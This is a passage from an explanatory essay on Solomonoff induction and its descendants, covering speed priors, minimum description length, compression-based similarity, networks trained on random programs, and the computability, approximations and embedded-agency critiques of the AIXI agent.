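Suwandi proves directly that after H bits of data, the distance between a fixed computable predictor and the full mixture is at least 0.68 × w × H − 1, where w is the weight in the mixture of a sequence that defeats the predictor. This lower bound grows without limit, but w can be tiny, which makes the growth slow. If the defeating sequence has a complexity of 20 bits, the bound rises above zero after about 1.5 million bits of data. If its complexity is 1,000 bits, that takes about 10^301 bits, far more than anyone will ever collect. The real distance may grow much sooner, because the predictor may also miss simpler patterns. But the diagonal proof alone gives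 no reason to expect a large predictor to be far from the mixture in practice.

Suwandi notes that the result leaves room for guarantees over a finite horizon or a narrower class of sources. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) provides one for a narrower class. It builds on the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2002 proposal to give less weight to slow programs. In this version, each program contributes 2^(-length) divided by the number of steps it takes to print the data. A program that never prints the data contributes nothing, and a very slow one contributes so little that one can safely ignore it. The resulting probabilities are therefore computable.

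Their guarantee covers sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's length. Suppose a 20-bit program takes n² steps to print the first n bits of a sequence. After a million bits, dividing by the running time has reduced the program's weight by about 40 bits, so the predictor's logarithmic score is at most about 60 bits worse than perfect. Its total squared error is then at most about 21, compared with about 7 for the ideal predictor. The bound on its error grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. For random sources, the predictor's loss over n bits exceeds that of a forecaster who knows the source by at most order √(n log n), so the extra loss per bit shrinks towards zero.

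This predictor keeps much of what makes Solomonoff induction attractive, but it is far too slow to use. Filan and colleagues' method for computing it takes doubly exponential time, and they prove that no polynomial-time method exists. If a program could calculate the forecasts in polynomial time, another could use the diagonal recipe to print, also in polynomial time, a sequence that they fail to predict. But the predictor is guaranteed to learn every sequence that can be printed in polynomial time, so no such program can exist.

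## What the ideal has been used for, and the dispute over AIXI

A theory that no computer can run might still be a useful standard for people who build or study learning systems. In *The Discovery of Algorithmic Probability* (1997), Solomonoff wrote that algorithmic probability can serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for induction systems. Rathmanner and Hutter adopt the phrase, and Sterkenburg criticises it. A gold standard should help people design or judge methods, and the evidence that this one has done so varies greatly in quality.

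### Established methods as approximations

Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that many familiar methods of inference are computable approximations to Solomonoff induction. One of their main examples is minimum description length (MDL), a principle developed by the information theorist Jorma Rissanen. MDL chooses the model that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and to encode the data with its help.

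Minimum description length (MDL) uses the same count of bits that favoured alternation over the fair coin. The model with the shortest total description by that count has the most weight in Solomonoff's sum. MDL keeps only that model, and it replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a code length that a computer can calculate.

Suppose a coin lands heads in 7 of 10 tosses. A fair-coin model needs 10 bits to encode the results. A model with a 70 per cent chance of heads needs only about 8.8 bits, but stating which of the 11 possible proportions we mean takes another 3.5 bits. The total is about 12.3 bits, so MDL selects the fair coin. With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the totals are 1,000 bits for the fair coin and about 891 for the biased one, so MDL selects the biased coin. Li and Vitanyi describe how a complicated enough polynomial passes exactly through any set of noisy measurements and then predicts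 new ones badly. MDL helps with this problem by counting the bits needed to state every coefficient.

Li and Vitanyi treat maximum likelihood and maximum entropy, two standard statistical principles, in the same way. They also tried using MDL to recognise handwritten characters. They mention that some experts found the claimed connections obvious, while others denied that any existed.

Their derivations show what these methods have in common, but they are weak evidence that Solomonoff's theory guided the people who developed them. Li and Vitanyi say their thesis covers principles formulated before Solomonoff's work as well as after it, and his theory cannot have guided the earlier ones. Even MDL has another source, since Rathmanner and Hutter trace it to the earlier principle of minimum message length.

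### Starting from the incomputable definition

The similarity measure that Ming Li and colleagues published in 2004 is a clearer case, because its incomputable definition came first. Two objects count as similar if a short program can turn either one into the other. The exact measure uses Kolmogorov complexity, so in practice people use the size of a compressed file instead. If two files compress to 1,000 bytes each and to 1,100 bytes together, the second adds only 100 bytes, and the distance is 100/1,000, or 0.1. If they compress to 1,990 bytes together, the distance is 0.99. According to Rathmanner and Hutter, this method correctly reconstructed the evolutionary tree of 24 mammals from their DNA, built a tree of more than 50 languages, and sorted pieces of music by composer.

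The ideal also helps users notice when the substitute fails. An object's distance from itself should be close to zero, since a very short program can copy it. The common compressor gzip searches only the previous 32,000 bytes or so for repetitions, so it can rate a long, irregular file as almost unrelated to an identical copy. A user who knows the definition can tell that the compressor caused the error and pick a better one.

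Grau-Moya and colleagues started from Solomonoff induction itself in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). According to Li and Teng, Grau-Moya's team ran random programs of limited length and running time on a universal computer and trained neural networks to predict the output. This closely follows the thought experiment that defines algorithmic probability, in which coin flips determine the program.

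A network trained this way can learn to weigh explanations without seeing a list of them. Suppose half of the training sequences are fair coin tosses and half alternate, starting with 0. Every alternating sequence begins 0101, but only one in 16 of the coin sequences does. So 33 out of 34 training sequences that begin 0101 continue with a 0. A network that minimises its logarithmic loss will learn to give the next 0 a probability of 33/34, which is exactly the weighted average of the two models' forecasts. With random programs as the source, the same training moves the network's forecasts towards a time-limited version of Solomonoff's sum. Running the programs takes a lot of computation, but that happens during training, and each later forecast takes little.

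Grau-Moya and colleagues tested several kinds of network, including transformers, the design behind today's language models. Larger models generally predicted better, and training on program outputs helped with other kinds of sequence. Some of the networks came close to the best possible forecasts on simpler sources, where a computer can calculate those forecasts. The networks can't be compared with full Solomonoff induction in this way. A 2026 follow-up, which Li and Teng cite, presents the approach as a form of data compression and lists imperfect training as an open problem. Li and Teng respond to that problem with bounds on the effect of small errors.

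This work is good evidence that the ideal can guide practice, since the experimenters used the definition of algorithmic probability to decide what data to generate. It doesn't show that such data would improve a leading commercial model, though Li and Teng offer a theoretical reason to expect some benefit on important kinds of task.

### From prediction to action

Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote several works discussed above, extended Solomonoff induction to agents in 2000. His agent, AIXI, takes an action at each step and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every environment a program can express and weights each one by its simplicity and its fit to the history so far. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total future reward, usually giving distant rewards less weight.

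Rathmanner and Hutter say that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible under Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the definition scores agents across all computable environments using the same preference for simplicity that AIXI uses to choose its actions.

Leike and Hutter (2017) prove in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that AIXI is incomputable, using a version of the diagonal argument. Suppose a program could calculate AIXI's actions. We could then write an environment that gives no reward while the agent's actions match the program's output, and the maximum reward forever after the first deviation. AIXI would learn that following the program brings no reward. But this environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some weight, and at some point the expected reward for deviating would exceed that for continuing.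 AIXI would then deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program calculates its actions.

### How incomputable is AIXI?

Some incomputable problems are harder than others, and Leike and Hutter rank them by the help a computer would need to solve them. With an imaginary device that answers every question about which ordinary programs halt, a computer could calculate any limit-computable quantity exactly. Harder problems need a second device that answers halting questions about computers equipped with the first, and so on. Limit-computable quantities are the hardest that an ordinary computer can approach through a series of estimates. Leike and Hutter require ideal agents, like predictors, to be at least limit computable, and in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) they write that a model that isn't would be "useless to guide practical research". They thus accept a form of the dismissal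 and ask whether it applies to AIXI.

Ties are a problem for exact AIXI. If the estimated values of two actions both approach 0.6, either estimate may be higher at any moment, so a program that recommends the action with the higher estimate might switch between them forever. A near-optimal version may take any action whose value is within a chosen margin of the best, which allows a program to give recommendations that eventually stop changing.

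The original definition of AIXI had a second defect, because it counted rewards only in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues with no further reward. The original agent chooses 0.01. Leike and Hutter count each reward when the agent receives it, which fixes the defect and makes the values easier to approximate. Their results for an agent with an unlimited future are as follows.

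| Version of AIXI | Original definition | Corrected definition |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Not limit-computable on some reference machines | Incomputable, but possibly limit-computable |
| Near-optimal | Not limit-computable on some reference machines | Limit-computable on every reference machine |

The abstract of the 2017 paper states without qualification that AIXI is not limit-computable. But for the corrected definition, the theorems about AIXI itself prove only that it is incomputable. The stronger theorem for that definition concerns an agent that knows it faces one specially built environment. The important result is that near-optimal AIXI passes Leike and Hutter's own test. Deadlines remain a problem, though, because an agent that must act at a fixed time cannot wait for its estimates to settle.

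Analysing the ideal also exposed a fault unrelated to computability. AIXI learns how much reward its own course of action brings, but it may never learn what other actions would do. If its starting weights make it predict disaster from an unfamiliar action, it may never try that action and so never discover the mistake. Tor Lattimore designed BayesExp, an agent that spends some of its time exploring to gain information. Leike and Hutter prove that a limit-computable version of it performs, on average over time, as well as the best possible agent in every computable environment, given suitable discounting of future rewards. Designers of other learning agents can use this warning about exploration without running AIXI.

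### Versions of AIXI that a computer can run

Hutter described a computable version of AIXI called AIXItl. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per move. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn, and it qualifies only if there is a proof that its estimates are never too high. AIXItl takes the action given by the qualifying program with the highest estimate. The work per move grows as t × 2^l, so with 100-bit programs and a million steps for each, a single move takes about 10^36 steps. AIXItl shows that a bounded version can have a precise guarantee, but it is too slow for anyone to use.

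Veness and colleagues built a practical program in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011) by replacing AIXI's vast class of environments with a narrow one. Their models are context trees, which predict the next bit from the last few bits. There are 458,330 such trees of depth up to five and about 210 billion of depth up to six. Context tree weighting calculates the exact weighted average over all of them by updating only one node at each level for each new bit. To choose an action, the program samples possible futures from this average instead of examining every one.

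The program started without knowing the rules and learned several small games, including mazes, tic-tac-toe, rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, and a simplified form of poker. It played most of them at or near the best possible level. In a version of Pac-Man with limited vision, it learned to find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill.

These results show that a much reduced AIXI can learn different tasks without a redesign for each. They provide little evidence about universal induction, because context trees miss simple patterns that need a longer memory. For example, a very short program can perfectly predict a sequence that repeats 49 zeros followed by a 1. A context tree of depth 20 predicts from only the last 20 symbols, so it cannot distinguish a run of 20 zeros from a run of 49, and at best it gives the 1 a probability of about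 1/30 each time.

The 2011 program is now mainly of historical interest. DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero (2019) also learned a model and planned by sampling from it, but it used neural networks instead of context trees. The similarity alone doesn't show that MuZero was based on AIXI. Theorists have continued to modify AIXI, and in 2023 Catt and colleagues published a variant that predicts its own actions.

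### Does "approximation" mean anything?

Sterkenburg objects that calling a system an approximation to Solomonoff induction tells us almost nothing about it. For any computable predictor, we can design a reference machine on which that predictor is the only program within some chosen limits on length and running time. A search within those limits then reproduces the predictor exactly. Laplace's rule, a neural network and a rule that always predicts rain would all qualify as approximations. The history of machine learning would therefore look like progress towards the ideal whatever researchers had built.

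He also sees little value in the advice to approximate the ideal. It doesn't specify which reference machine to use or which approximation will do better in the near future, and every approximation loses the guarantee that made the ideal attractive. He thinks the only advice left is to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks, "did we need all this math for that?" A defender could add that simpler hypotheses should get more weight. Sterkenburg answers that every predictor favours whatever is short in some code, so this excludes nothing until someone justifies a particular code. He would prefer researchers to ask which assumptions their methods make and which data those assumptions suit.

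His example is *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor* (2025) by Mingard and colleagues. They studied networks that compute yes-or-no functions of several yes-or-no inputs. With seven inputs, such a function is a table of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 possible tables. If all tables were equally likely, a network with random connection strengths would almost never produce a function as simple as "always no". But they found that random networks strongly favour simple functions. The probability of a function falls roughly as 2^(-complexity), where complexity is an estimate based on a standard compression algorithm. The way they drew the random strengths made little difference. They suggest that this preference helps to explain why trained networks predict new cases well, and they note a similarity to Solomonoff induction.

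Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be important but doubts that Solomonoff induction adds anything to it. The networks favour functions that are simple by one particular measure, which happens to suit much real data. Calling that measure a stand-in for "the" universal measure of simplicity doesn't explain why it suits the data or when it will fail.

He is right that the label is empty when someone can choose the machine and the limits afterwards, but it has more content if they are fixed in advance. If programs must be written in an ordinary programming language and fit within 1,000 bits, a network with a billion learned numbers will not normally qualify, so the network and a search within that limit are different predictors that an experiment can compare. The theory doesn't justify the choice of language, as Neth's dilemma also shows, so the designer has to justify it. Sterkenburg's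 argument also doesn't affect the similarity measure or the training on random programs. In both cases researchers took a specific procedure from the theory and could test whether it worked.

### Poe, Shannon and chess

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has made a well-known defence of ideal methods that no computer can run. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must have a person hidden inside. He was right, but he reasoned partly that no machine could play chess, because moves in a game do not follow from one another as steps in a calculation do. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by examining every continuation to the end of the game and working backwards. No computer could finish that search, but anyone who understood it no longer shared Poe's confusion. Yudkowsky concludes that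 people who cannot say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power do not yet understand it, and he regards Solomonoff induction and AIXI as the same kind of progress as Shannon's.

Critics on internet forums reply, correctly, that Shannon's procedure was at least finite, while no ordinary computer, however big, would finish Solomonoff's sum. AIXItl is a closer match for Shannon's procedure because it is also finite and hopelessly slow. But Shannon's search would find perfect moves, while AIXItl would find only the best policy within its limits.

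The difference matters less for Yudkowsky's main point, which is about removing confusion. Solomonoff's definition explains how a machine could weigh hypotheses that nobody had listed for it, and its incomputability doesn't make the explanation less clear. But the comparison is misleading if it leads people to expect the same practical success. Shannon's paper also proposed stopping the search after a few moves and scoring the resulting positions, and in 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion with a much refined version of that method. Programmers could test each refinement by playing games, which is more reliable than testing a general predictor by cross-validation.

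### An agent outside its world

Another objection to AIXI would remain even if it were computable. AIXI treats its environment as a separate machine that receives actions and returns observations and rewards. It can predict that rewards will stop after a certain action, but it cannot represent that its own calculations run on a physical computer, which the action might damage. Some forum critics conclude that building a real agent requires a new theory, not just better approximations to AIXI.

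Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, work on such a theory in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Their agents consider whole universes that include the agent itself, and predict their own actions as well as their observations. An agent's choice is then evidence about the rest of the world, including other agents that resemble it.

This changes how the agents behave in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two identical agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent will defect, since defecting earns more whatever the other does. An embedded agent expects its twin to choose as it does, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is rational, and Meulemans and colleagues defend it.

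The new agents are not computable either. The theory uses a reflective oracle so that each agent can include others of its own kind among its hypotheses. This oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that can consult the same device. Meulemans and colleagues have therefore addressed the objection about self-modelling but not the one about incomputability. They suggest the result could be a gold standard for agents that learn alongside one another.
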